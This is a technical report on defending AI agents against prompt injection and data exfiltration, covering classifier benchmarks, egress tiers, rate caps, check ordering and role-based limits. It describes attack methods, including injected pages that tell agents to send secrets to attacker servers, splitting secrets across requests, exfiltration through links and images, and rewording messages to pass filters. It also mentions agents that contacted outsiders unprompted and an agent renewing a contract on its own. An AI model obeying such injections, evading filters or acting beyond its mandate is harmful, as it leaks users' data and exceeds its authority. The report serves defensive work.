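A prompt-injection classifier scores each page before the agent reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter drops the page, stops the task or alerts someone. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the AI search company Perplexity, built a dataset of 38,675 pairs of pages from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. The two pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection. About 32,000 of the injections came from real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers trained two small detectors, both named BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs and used the rest to compare the text detector with 16 other models.

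The table shows some of the results for HTML pages. The detection rates are approximate and follow from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Injections detected | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

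A large general model is evidently not the best choice for detecting injections. BrowseSafe-Guard beat all the general models and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading ones, but it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test pages. The collection method also favours detectors. A page entered the set only if an existing classifier or a list of telltale phrases had flagged it and three language models had mostly agreed that it contained an injection, so attacks that fool such models are probably missing.

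A filter's accuracy also depends on the format of the page. When BrowseSafe-Guard read the same pages as Markdown, a simpler text format that many agents use, its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single format and 88% when an alarm in any of three formats counted as a detection. Checking all three formats would presumably also add false alarms.

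Chen and colleagues also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page containing it when asked only to classify the page. A separate check can therefore help even if it uses the same model as the agent.

Much of what an agent reads is short output from tools, such as a calendar entry or a confirmation message, rather than web pages. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on such output. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any model, so every result was known to be harmless. Liu then inserted attacks into the data and replayed the calls.

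The detector PIGuard caught 95% of injections on an older benchmark, BIPIA, with its threshold set for 1% false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate on AgentDojo, it caught 2%. At its normal threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, including the message "Password updated." These false alarms would have stopped 60% of the tasks, because one is enough to interrupt a task with several steps.

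Horizon-Labs' detector did best on the agent tasks. It caught 82% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench, and flagged less than 1% of harmless outputs on either. On BIPIA it caught only 38%. Liu attributes the differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard was trained on complete BIPIA inputs, and Horizon-Labs' detector on text that resembles agents' tool output. An operator therefore learns more from testing a detector on their own agent's traffic than from a published score.

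Other studies show similar variation. ProtectAI's public classifier caught 89% of attacks with 7% false alarms in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), which tested text retrieved from document collections. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), version 2 of ProtectAI's classifier caught 8% of injections hidden in outside content, with 4.2% false alarms. *When Benchmarks Lie* also tested a language model as the judge, with four different prompts. Depending on the prompt, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of the injections, with false alarms between 1.4% and 18.9%.

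### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use fixed attacks, but a real attacker can revise one that fails. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) comes closer to real conditions because it draws on a public contest to make an email assistant send a message the user hadn't requested. The organisers later ran their detectors on 25,323 successful attack emails from the first phase. Text classifiers caught 60–68% and a language-model judge caught 99.4%, with no false alarms. In the second phase, the judge caught 96.5% of 3,688 attacks. However, contestants wrote many of the emails to beat other defences, so these results don't show how well the judge would have done if everyone had targeted it.

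*PromptArmor* (2025) reports low error rates for its own language-model filter, even after an automated tool adapted attacks to it. That test used five attack templates, all generated by one method. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection.

Chen and colleagues tested adaptive injections against agents that read pages without a separate filter. Their program planted an injection and revised its text based on the agent's response, up to 64 times per task. Across 1,024 tasks and seven agents, the original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks. After revision, they worked on 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for the other five. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often against the two strongest agents, at 8% and 29%.

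An attacker who plants text on a web page can seldom watch a stranger's agent respond 64 times, but they can often practise on the same commercial agent through their own account. If they can also obtain the filter, as they can when a detector is publicly downloadable, they can practise against both. A filter is therefore likely to stop careless and widespread attacks much more reliably than an attack aimed at a particular operator.

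### Filters on each tool call

Agents also send and receive data through tools, and a filter at a gateway can inspect both what a call sends and what it returns. In June 2026, AWS added its content filters, Bedrock Guardrails, to the policy feature of AgentCore. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the filters can check the inputs of every call to a tool, model or other agent behind the gateway, and the outputs of every action the policy authorises. They look for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information.

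An operator could use this to stop an agent from putting a customer's details into a public support ticket, even though the agent is allowed to create tickets. The same policy could block an injection in the ticketing tool's reply before the agent reads it. AWS runs the checks outside the agent's code, so the agent can't skip them on calls through the gateway. AWS also logs every policy decision. As with AgentCore's rate limits, a script that reaches the internet by another route avoids the filter. AWS's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

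### Delay, privacy and blocked work

Every filter adds delay. A pattern search adds little, but a classifier has to process the page before the agent can read it, and a filter for outgoing data may have to hold an upload until it has scanned the whole file. Metere's strictest setting releases messages at fixed intervals, which users of an interactive agent would notice. Classifiers also cost money. A research agent that opens hundreds of pages needs hundreds of classifications, at up to 18 cents each with the most expensive model that Chen and colleagues priced.

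Filters also need access to the material they are meant to protect. Once an operator decrypts HTTPS traffic, the filter can read passwords, private messages and medical searches along with any stolen data. If the filter sends text to an outside model for classification, the model's provider receives it too. Even a check of host names reveals which sites an agent visits. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* notes that WebFetch contacts Anthropic by default even when a company runs Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so Anthropic still receives those host names.

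Operators probably notice blocked work before any other drawback of content filters. A filter may block a page about prompt injection because its examples look like attacks, or stop a coding agent from uploading a file of random-looking test keys that it needs to send. Some models also refuse to classify pages, as Claude Fable 5.1 did for 25–30% of them in Chen and colleagues' test. Its false-alarm rate on HTML rises from 6.5% to 23.6% if each refusal counts as an alarm. If an operator treats refusals as safe instead, those pages go through unchecked, including any that contain real attacks.

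## How tiers, rate caps and content filters affect one another

A content filter raises fewer false alarms when it has fewer requests to examine, and the egress tier largely determines how many that is. A rate cap limits how often an agent can retry a message that the filter has refused. The order of the checks matters because some are quick and exact, while others are slow and sometimes wrong.

### One request through all the checks

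Suppose a company's research agent asks for a page of statistics on a public website, and all its traffic goes through a proxy that decrypts HTTPS. A sensible proxy would handle the request in this order:

1. **Identity.** The proxy works out which agent sent the request, and for which user or task, so that it can apply the right tier and cap.
2. **Destination.** It compares the host name with the agent's tier. Only then does it look up the numerical address and check that the address isn't private.
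3. **Method.** It decrypts the request and checks that the tier permits a GET on this site.
4. **Rate cap.** It takes one permit from the agent's allowance and one from the group's.
5. **Outgoing filter.** It searches the URL, headers and body for private data.
6. **Fetch.** It adds a login key if the site needs one, sends the request and receives the reply.
7. **Incoming filter.** It checks the page for injected instructions before the agent can read it.

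A refusal at any step ends the process. If the site replies with a redirect, the proxy has to treat the new address as a new request, starting again at the destination check. Otherwise, an attacker could use a redirect on a permitted site to collect data elsewhere. Adding the login key after the outgoing filter keeps the filter from reporting it as a leaked secret.

Cloudflare's *Order of enforcement* describes a similar sequence in Gateway, a product that filters companies' internet traffic. Gateway applies rules about DNS lookups, then network connections, then HTTP requests. Its last step is to scan the body of a request for private data and viruses.

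The operator of a blocked site may still notice an attempt to reach it. Gateway checks that a server responds before it applies its network and HTTP rules, so the server receives an opening packet even if Gateway then blocks the connection. The packet contains none of the agent's data, but a company that wants to stop it from being sent has to add a separate firewall rule. According to Envoy's *External Authorization*, one common arrangement of that open-source proxy may also open the outbound connection before authorization finishes, unless the operator changes a setting.

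### Why exact checks come first

If a request needs the approval of every stage, the order of the stages affects the resources used for checking but not which requests get through. Cloudflare moved its network rules ahead of its HTTP rules in July 2025, and its *Gateway will now evaluate Network policies before HTTP policies* (2025) says the change doesn't affect which traffic Gateway filters, although users may see different notifications.

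Suppose a host-name check takes 0.1 milliseconds and refuses 30% of requests, while a classifier takes 200 milliseconds and refuses 1%. If the host check runs first, the average request takes 0.1 + 0.7 × 200 = 140.1 milliseconds. If the classifier runs first, it takes 200 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 200.1 milliseconds. In general, if the checks refuse requests independently, the fastest order runs them by time taken divided by share of requests refused, lowest first. That ratio is about 0.33 for the host check and 20,000 for the classifier.

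Early exact checks also protect privacy. If the proxy has already refused the destination, a classifier on another company's servers never receives the message.

An exact check can come before the classifier on incoming text as well. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a rule that uses the author's relationship to the repository and the vetting an item has passed to decide whether an agent may read it. GitHub Next added the rule because content filters have trouble with reworded attacks and false alarms. A trusted author can still paste in hostile text without noticing, so a classifier remains useful after this check.

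The order in which rules are evaluated affects the outcome when one rule can override or skip others, and it may differ from the order in an administrator's list. In one Cloudflare example, the first rule listed allows sites hosted in the United States and the second blocks `example.com`. Cloudflare's Gateway blocks the site wherever it is hosted, because it checks the domain name before the DNS lookup and the hosting country afterwards.

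### When a stage is unavailable

If a stage depends on a separate service, the operator has to choose whether it fails closed or open when that service is unavailable.

By default, Envoy refuses a request if the authorization service is unavailable. If the rate-limit service returns an error, however, Envoy lets the request through unless the operator has chosen otherwise, according to Envoy's *Rate limit*, and a counter records how many requests passed this way. The difference is reasonable because a missing authorization check could let an agent reach anything, whereas a missing cap matters most to an operator who relies on it to limit theft.

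Content filters can fail open too, and an application may not detect it. Microsoft filters the text that goes into and out of models in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it and returns the usual success code. Only an error message inside the response shows that the filter didn't run. If a filter fails open when it times out, an attacker might get text past it by making the text slow to process.

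Failing closed everywhere also has a drawback, because the agent loses web access whenever any check is down. If each of the six checks in the example is available 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, all six are available together 99.4% of the time. The agent therefore loses about four hours of web access a month, compared with 43 minutes for a single check.

A mixed policy avoids much of this loss. The destination and method checks can run on the proxy itself and fail closed. If the group's shared counter fails, each proxy can use a low local cap. If the outgoing filter fails, the proxy can hold requests to public sites but keep serving requests to internal servers. An agent can keep working without the incoming filter if it reads only material from trusted authors.

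If one stage fails open, the remaining controls limit the damage. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Agentic Workflows as three layers, each of which limits the impact of failures in the layers above it. The top layer limits the number of tool calls and cleans the agent's output, and the layer below it includes the firewall's allowlist. If the cleaning step fails, the allowlist still restricts which servers the agent can contact.

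### The *Silent Egress* experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay compared several of these controls against the same attack. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, put a secret in its context, and gave it a tool for making web requests. They then asked it to summarize a web page containing an instruction, written to look like a system requirement, to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's request reached that server.

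The researchers put the instruction in one of four parts of the page: the title, the description, the body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction told it to send the secret either whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

The attack succeeded in 423 runs, or 88% (the abstract gives 0.89). In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server. When the agent sent the secret whole, the position of the instruction made little difference, and the attack succeeded in at least 29 of 30 runs in every combination.

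In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless. A filter that checks only the answer would have missed these leaks, because the data left in a tool call before the agent wrote its answer.

The researchers then tested defences against one version of the attack, in which the instruction was in the page's body, there was no redirect, and the secret was sent in a single request. Each row in the table represents 30 runs.

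| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs with a successful leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags together | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| All of these together | 0 | 0 |

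The two prompt defences together still let 57% of the attacks succeed. The test had only 30 runs, so the 95% confidence interval, about 39% to 73%, is too wide to show whether the warning works better with the tags than without them.

The allowlist result doesn't depend on the sample size in the same way. A program compared each requested domain with a fixed list, so it would also have blocked the attacker's domain in 3,000 runs. However, the researchers chose a domain that was clearly off the list. The test didn't cover attackers who can collect data at a permitted site, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge could happen through compromised sites and open redirects.

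The content filter results are hard to interpret. The filters checked requests outside the model, yet the agent attempted far fewer leaks when they were on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the entropy filter was active, but they don't explain how the model would have known about the filter. They also suggest that the keyword filter rarely triggered because the model sometimes changed the form of the secret. A changed secret should have passed the filter and reached the server, but none did. The test unfairly favored the rules against suspicious addresses, which blocked any path containing "collect", a word in the paper's example of an attack address.

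Lan and colleagues say the experiment also favours the attacker because the secret was in plain view and the system prompt was minimal. However, the attacks were simple, and a more skilled attacker might have done better. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. For simple attacks, evidence from newer agents suggests the opposite. In Chen and colleagues' tests, unrevised injections worked on at most 4% of tasks, although revised ones worked far more often.

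The 88% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current commercial agent. The allowlist's advantage over prompt defences is more likely to apply to other agents, because the allowlist works the same way whichever model the agent uses.

### Running totals for each agent

In half of the 480 runs, the injected instruction told the agent to split the secret across four requests. This reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data from 96.7% to 26.3%. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 185 of these 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when it sent the secret whole.

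The 73% figure is only a rough guide. Lan and colleagues count a fragment of a secret as sensitive data, so splitting a secret should have been much less effective at hiding it. Their measure may have missed some fragments. They also report a lower rate for the first three requests together than for the first alone, which is impossible under their definition. They don't say how often all four pieces arrived, so the number of complete thefts is unknown.

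Regardless of these numbers, a filter that examines each request separately can't find a secret spread across several requests. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests with one another and limiting the rate for each session.

The proxy can keep a running total, for each agent, of the data it can't account for, such as free text in addresses at unfamiliar sites. It then refuses any request that would take the day's total above a set limit. With a limit of 500 bytes, an agent could send ten requests with 50 such bytes each, and the proxy would refuse an eleventh of the same size even though it looks as harmless as the others. The proxy can also join the text of the agent's recent requests and search it for secrets the operator already knows.

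Metere's monitor keeps a separate budget for each destination. But as with rate caps, one total has to cover all unfamiliar sites and all agents working on the same task.

Like a rate cap, a running total can't stop the theft of a short password. A search of the combined text can also miss pieces the agent has encoded. The operator has to store recent messages, some of them private, and choose a limit that suits the work. A research agent may send hundreds of ordinary search queries a day, so a limit of 500 bytes would soon stop it.

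### How a tier reduces false alarms

In an illustrative case, a company's agents send 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 leak private data. The outgoing filter detects 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It therefore raises 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of alerts are real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking one day's alerts takes about 84 hours.

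Now suppose the company narrows the tier. Agents download packages from an internal server, and the proxy refuses requests to sites the agents don't need. Outsiders can't read the internal server, so the filter doesn't need to inspect requests to it. The filter then inspects 2,000 requests a day. Even if these still include all 10 leaks, the filter raises 9 real alerts and about 20 false ones, so about 31% of alerts are real. Checking them all takes about two and a half hours.

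The filter is exactly as accurate as before. If N is the number of requests it inspects, L the number of leaks among them, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

dL / (dL + f(N − L))

The tier raises this share by reducing N. It also lets the operator make the filter more sensitive. A setting with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 100 false alerts a day among 2,000 requests, still far fewer than the original 1,000, and might catch the leak that the filter missed.

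In practice, a narrower tier would probably block some of the leaks too. The calculation could also be too optimistic because it assumes that no data leaks through traffic the filter no longer inspects. That assumption is plausible for an internal package server but not for a public code host, so an operator shouldn't exempt a site from inspection merely because it is on the allowlist.

### One list for requests and links

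GitHub Agentic Workflows also applies its network allowlist to the comments and bug reports an agent writes, replacing links to hosts outside the list with "(redacted)". This helps prevent leaks that happen when a reader clicks a link or another program previews it. The agent's firewall can't stop these leaks because the request comes from outside the sandbox.

Operators can also set a list of allowed addresses for links. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, this list applies to incoming text as well, so GitHub removes unlisted addresses from issues and pull requests before the agent reads them. If someone posted the bug report from OpenAI's example in a repository with such a list, the agent would presumably see the command without the attacker's address.

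A single list of hosts for both requests and links is easier to maintain and keeps the rules for both consistent. But a host that an operator adds for one purpose is also allowed for the other. If the operator adds a public forum so that the agent's comments can link to it, the agent can also connect to the forum. A separate list for links avoids this, although each entry still allows links in both directions.

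GitHub combines link redaction with caps on what an agent can publish. The agent has no write permission, so it submits a request, and a separate job checks it and publishes the result. By default, an agent can create one issue and post one comment per run. This prevents it from creating many issues, but a single issue can hold 65,000 characters, enough to leak a lot of data. GitHub therefore also removes secrets and runs an AI-based threat detector.

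### When one control weakens another

A filter can't read traffic that the proxy doesn't decrypt. An administrator might exempt a website from decryption because a program that uses it rejects the proxy's certificate. In Cloudflare's Gateway, a "Do Not Inspect" rule does this, but it also makes matching traffic skip all other HTTP rules, including scans for private data, restrictions on methods or paths, and even rules that block the site. Blocking the site then requires a DNS or network rule.

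Some filters also cover only certain kinds of traffic. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*, Google's content filter inspects an agent's outgoing traffic only when it goes to MCP servers, services that follow OpenAI's format, or other agents over the A2A protocol. An operator who also allows an ordinary website can't assume that this filter checks what the agent sends there. A byte cap is still useful there because a proxy can count encrypted data without reading it.

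Blocked requests can use up the rate cap. The proxy described above applies the cap before the outgoing filter, so a request that the filter refuses has already used a permit. For example, an installer might try to upload seven diagnostic reports, making four attempts at each in quick succession because they are refused. Its 28 requests exceed the 20 permits in the earlier token bucket example, so the proxy starts to refuse the agent's legitimate requests too.

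Moving the cap after the filter would save those permits, but the agent could then send the filter an unlimited number of messages. This would cost money and help an attacker, since an agent can reword a message until the filter accepts it. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent may learn from each refusal or repeat the same mistake. A separate, small allowance for refused requests deals with both problems. The main allowance remains available for legitimate work until the agent uses up the smaller one, at which point the proxy pauses the agent's web access and alerts someone.

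The error code also affects whether a program retries a blocked request. Envoy returns 403 ("forbidden") when a request isn't authorized and 429 ("too many requests") when the agent has exceeded its cap. Many programs retry automatically after a 429 but give up after a 403, so a content filter that returns the wrong code can cause needless retries. If the operator sets Envoy's rate limiter to fail closed, it returns 500, a general server error, when the rate-limit service is down. Many programs retry after a 500 too, which adds traffic during the outage.

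The hardest conflict to prevent arises when an operator who has installed a content filter feels safe enough to allow more websites. The operator is then relying more on the filter, but the wider tier makes it less useful. In the false-alarm example, widening the tier again would raise the number of daily alerts from 29 to 1,009, and staff would probably stop checking them carefully. If the filter missed a leak, the agent could also send data to many more places.

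### Which control limits which harm

The table below shows what protection would remain if one control failed, assuming that all the agent's traffic passes through the controls and that the proxy can decrypt it.

| Harm | Egress tier | Rate cap | Content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a password or key | Stops it at unlisted hosts, but not at listed hosts where an attacker can collect data | Almost no effect, because one request is enough | Catches known secrets and common formats, but can miss disguised ones |
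| Theft of a large file | Limits the destinations, and a read-only rule removes ordinary uploads | Slows the theft and gives staff time to notice | Catches recognisable data, but can miss encrypted files |
| Harmful pages and packages | Excludes unlisted sources, but not bad material on listed ones | Limits how much the agent can fetch, but one page may be enough | Catches many standard injections and fewer adapted ones |
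| Unauthorized actions on other systems | Blocks unlisted systems, and rules on methods and paths narrow access to the rest | Limits the number of actions, but not the damage from one | May catch private data or known attack text, but seldom knows whether the user wanted the action |
| Overloaded websites | Protects unlisted sites only | Main control, but covers only one operator's agents | Almost no effect |
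| High running costs | Reduces the number of pages to process and inspect | Main control, through limits on requests and tokens | Adds costs of its own |

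## Setting limits for different agent roles

How tight each control should be depends on the agent's role, meaning its job and the data and tools that job requires. Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing programs, separates local agents from shared ones. A developer sets up a local agent with personal login keys and a mix of tools and expects it to do almost anything, while a company builds a shared agent for one task. Octopus Deploy argues that this narrow scope makes a shared agent easier to secure with ordinary security policies. Nobody can list in advance what an all-purpose assistant needs, so splitting it into several narrow roles is often the most useful first step.

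### From a role to a set of limits

An operator can work out the limits for a role in six steps:

1. List the data the agent can read, including login keys, saved memories and anything its connectors open.
2. List the text it reads that outsiders can write, such as emails, web pages, bug reports and packages.
3. List the actions it must take outside the sandbox, and who receives the result.
4. Choose the lowest egress tier that permits those actions.
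5. Set rate caps from what the agent uses in normal work.
6. Choose content filters for the harms that remain.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines three terms that help with the first three steps. An agent's "reachable surface" is everything it can read, change or contact. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible once the controls are working. Its "maximum completed effect" is the worst thing it can finish before someone or something else has to decide. If an agent summarizes customer cases and drafts replies, requiring approval before it sends them lowers its maximum completed effect. But the agent has still read the records, and it may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

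The third step should list actions as well as hosts. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the vendor and amount are both within the rules, neither a tier nor a cap would stop the payment, even though renewing the contract is a legal commitment that nobody asked the agent to make.

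NVIDIA suggests recording such decisions in a template, which it calls an agent blueprint, for each kind of work. The template lists the goals, tools, allowed services, data scope, write permissions, human review points and logging.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a rule of thumb for spotting dangerous roles. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker needs all three, because the private data is what they steal, the untrusted content carries their instructions to the agent, and the external communication sends the data back to them.

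Users often create this combination by accident when they add tools from different sources. A single tool can also have all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public bug reports, open private repositories and create pull requests that others could see. He doubts that filters solve the problem, because catching 95% of attacks is still "a failing grade" in web security.

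Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, but with a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's version covers more than Willison's, because B includes sensitive systems and C includes making changes. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete a production database breaks Meta's rule even if it can't send data to anyone.

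The hardest part of applying either version is deciding what counts as external communication. A GET request counts because its URL can carry data, and a link that a user might click also counts. So a coding agent restricted to reading public websites still has property C.

The rule also barely addresses harm to outsiders. An agent with only A and C can still attack or deceive strangers. Meta writes that an injection will have no meaningful impact if an agent has no sensitive access, but that may be true only of the impact on the operator's data. AISI's agents contacted real people in July 2026 without any attacker's instructions, and removing private data from their sandboxes would not have prevented it. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges.

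### An email assistant that needs all three

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot, which reads new messages, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. A spam email could contain instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta considers removing each property in turn.

If A is removed, the assistant processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. This blocks spam, but the assistant can no longer help with messages from new clients or strangers. A hostile message could still get through if a friend forwards it or loses control of an account. Removing B cuts off the assistant's access to the inbox, which is acceptable in a test environment, but elsewhere the assistant needs the inbox to do its job.

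Restricting C is the most practical choice. The assistant can draft any message but can send it only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked it. Messages to trusted recipients can still leak data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, which let an agent email its own user without approval. The messages could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker's server. An email assistant's messages should therefore not load external images.

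Some tasks can also be split into stages with different limits. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access and no sensitive data, then permanently loses communication before it opens internal systems. An analyst's agent could gather market figures from the web, disconnect, and then compare the figures with the company's sales. The web text remains in the agent's context, so the connection has to stay off until the session ends.

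### Limits for five roles

The table applies the six steps to five roles. All numbers are illustrative, and an operator would replace them with figures from their own logs.

| Role | Tier | Permitted methods | Cap | Filters | Who approves exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Internal package server and one private repository | GET and HEAD for packages; Git downloads and pushes for the repository | Burst of 300 requests, then 30 a minute; 5 MB sent an hour | Search for secrets in commits and pull requests | Repository maintainer; security staff for any public host |
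| Research agent on the open web | Open internet, except private addresses and a blocklist | GET and HEAD | Burst of 20 requests, then 30 a minute; two connections per site | Check on where URLs came from; injection classifier on pages | Team lead, for each form or login |
| Browsing agent logged in as its user | Only the sites the current task needs | GET on sites it reads; GET and POST where it must act | 30 page loads per task; one purchase or message per approval | Injection classifier; check for private data typed into pages | The user, for each purchase or message |
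| Support agent with customer records | Ticket system and customer database | Read one customer's record; save one draft reply | One customer per ticket; 60 tickets an hour | Search for other customers' data; removal of outside links and images | Support supervisor; data-protection staff for new data |
| Agent under security evaluation | The simulated network only | Any inside the simulation, none outside | Fixed token budget; pause after the first attempt to leave | Perhaps none on the model; live monitoring of traffic | Someone outside the test team, for each run |

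The coding agent appears to have all three properties, since it reads private code, reads bug reports and publishes changes. The tier limits the third, because outsiders can't read the package server or the private repository. Anyone can read what the agent pushes to a public repository, so a person should review each change before the agent pushes it.

OpenAI describes a coding agent fixing a bug in a private repository. The repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may open a draft pull request but not merge it, so the change doesn't reach production even if the agent follows the instruction. Meta's hypothetical internal coding agent keeps access to production systems but reads only material from authors the company trusts. This allows faster work but suits only a company that can trace who wrote everything the agent reads.

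The research agent has broad access to sites because it holds little private data that could leak. Meta would run a similar agent in a restricted sandbox with no saved logins, and tell the user how the agent might share their data. The user's question can be sensitive, as when a company investigates a firm it wants to buy, and so can saved memories. Willison reports that Ayush Paul got Claude's chat service to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow links that spelled out the answers letter by letter. Anthropic has since closed that route, but a research agent is still safer without a memory of earlier conversations.

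The logged-in browsing agent needs all three properties for almost everything it does. Meta's travel assistant asks the user to confirm every booking or payment, and opens only URLs that trusted sources returned. The same controls suit the browsing agent. The limit of one purchase per approval prevents an injected instruction from triggering several orders when the user approved only one.

The best protection for the support agent is to control who receives what. If it can read only the record of the customer who opened the ticket, and can reply only to that customer, an attacker who writes in can obtain only their own data. This depends on verifying the customer's identity and on preventing the reply from sending data anywhere else. Willison writes that in an attack on Salesforce's AgentForce, researchers submitted instructions through a public sales form. When an employee later asked the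 AI about that entry, it put customers' email addresses into an image URL, and the data reached the researchers' server.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of whoever is using it, even inside a company. It reports that NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, found agents that held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.

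An evaluation agent gets the narrowest tier because its operators may have switched off other safeguards to measure what the model can do. Staff can install its tools beforehand. If a test requires internet access, someone who doesn't depend on the result should approve the access.

### Building a list from observed traffic

Operators rarely know every host an agent needs. *Egress Control for AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide, recommends running real tasks through a proxy in log-only mode, which records each destination without blocking any, then turning the record into an allowlist and enforcing it. According to the guide, a list written from memory tends to be too permissive and still miss hosts the work requires.

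A trial can still miss hosts that an agent rarely needs. If one task in 100 uses a particular host, a trial of 100 independent tasks has a 37% chance of never contacting it, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. With 300 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. Choosing tasks deliberately, including some from the end of the month or after a failed build, works better than waiting for more traffic.

The opposite error, copying every logged host into the allowlist, is more dangerous because the log may include connections the operator wants to ban. During the trial, the agent may have followed an injected instruction, sent usage data to a software vendor, or tried an unfamiliar file-sharing site when its first upload failed. The allowlist would keep allowing these connections after the trial. The agent is also on an open tier while in log-only mode, so the trial should use invented records and keys that open nothing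 valuable.

Someone therefore has to justify each host before it goes on the list. The practitioner's guide sorts destinations into model providers, tools and data services, and package registries. It says agents should usually reach registries only during a build. Tools and data services need the most care, because they accept free text and the agent may have login rights there. The reviewer can ask whether an outsider could read anything the agent writes to the host. A reviewer who asked this would have excluded webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. Willison notes that Google's coding tool Antigravity had this site on its browser's default list.

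Tools need their own allowlists. An MCP server often runs outside the agent's sandbox and makes its own connections, so an allowlist that covers only the agent won't limit them. The guide recommends sending this traffic through the same proxy as the agent's, with a narrower allowlist for each server. A server that connects to one online service needs only that service on its list.

An entry can also become dangerous after approval. The image address in the Salesforce attack passed the company's check because its domain was still on the list of permitted sources, but the domain's registration had expired and the researchers had registered it themselves. An expiry date on each entry would force someone to check it again, but work would occasionally break when nobody renewed an entry in time.

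Operators can use the same logs to set caps. Suppose a coding agent's busiest normal tasks send 280 requests while installing packages and then no more than 20 a minute. A burst of 300 and a refill of 30 a minute would leave some room for both. The operator should first check whether any of those tasks was stuck in a loop, because a cap set above a loop's traffic won't stop the next one.

### Who may change a rule

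A tier gives little protection if anyone can widen it when a task fails. Anthropic says that in the cloud version of Claude Code, an organization's Owner can create a shared environment with Limited access and a standard list of domains. Other members can use it but see only a read-only summary of its settings. The Owner can also make one environment the default for the organization.

But administrators cannot push one allowlist to every member's environments. Members can create personal environments with their own lists, so they can choose not to use the shared list. Claude Tag, where Claude works in a company's chat channels under an identity the whole organization shares, is stricter. Its sessions can run only in organization-level environments, so members cannot substitute a personal list.

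NVIDIA recommends a company-wide denylist that users cannot override, either through their settings or by giving approval. Local teams could then add the hosts they need, but not ones the company has blocked. The denylist should supplement each role's allowlist, not replace it.

The practitioner's guide advises keeping the allowlist in version control next to the agent's code, where colleagues can review each new destination. But if a coding agent has write access to that repository, an injected instruction could make it add an attacker's host to its own list. The policy should therefore be in a repository the agent can't change, and the proxy should load only versions that a person has approved. NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* describes a further step, in which the sandbox enforces a signed policy bundle. The digital signature lets the software detect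 changes made by anyone without the signing key.

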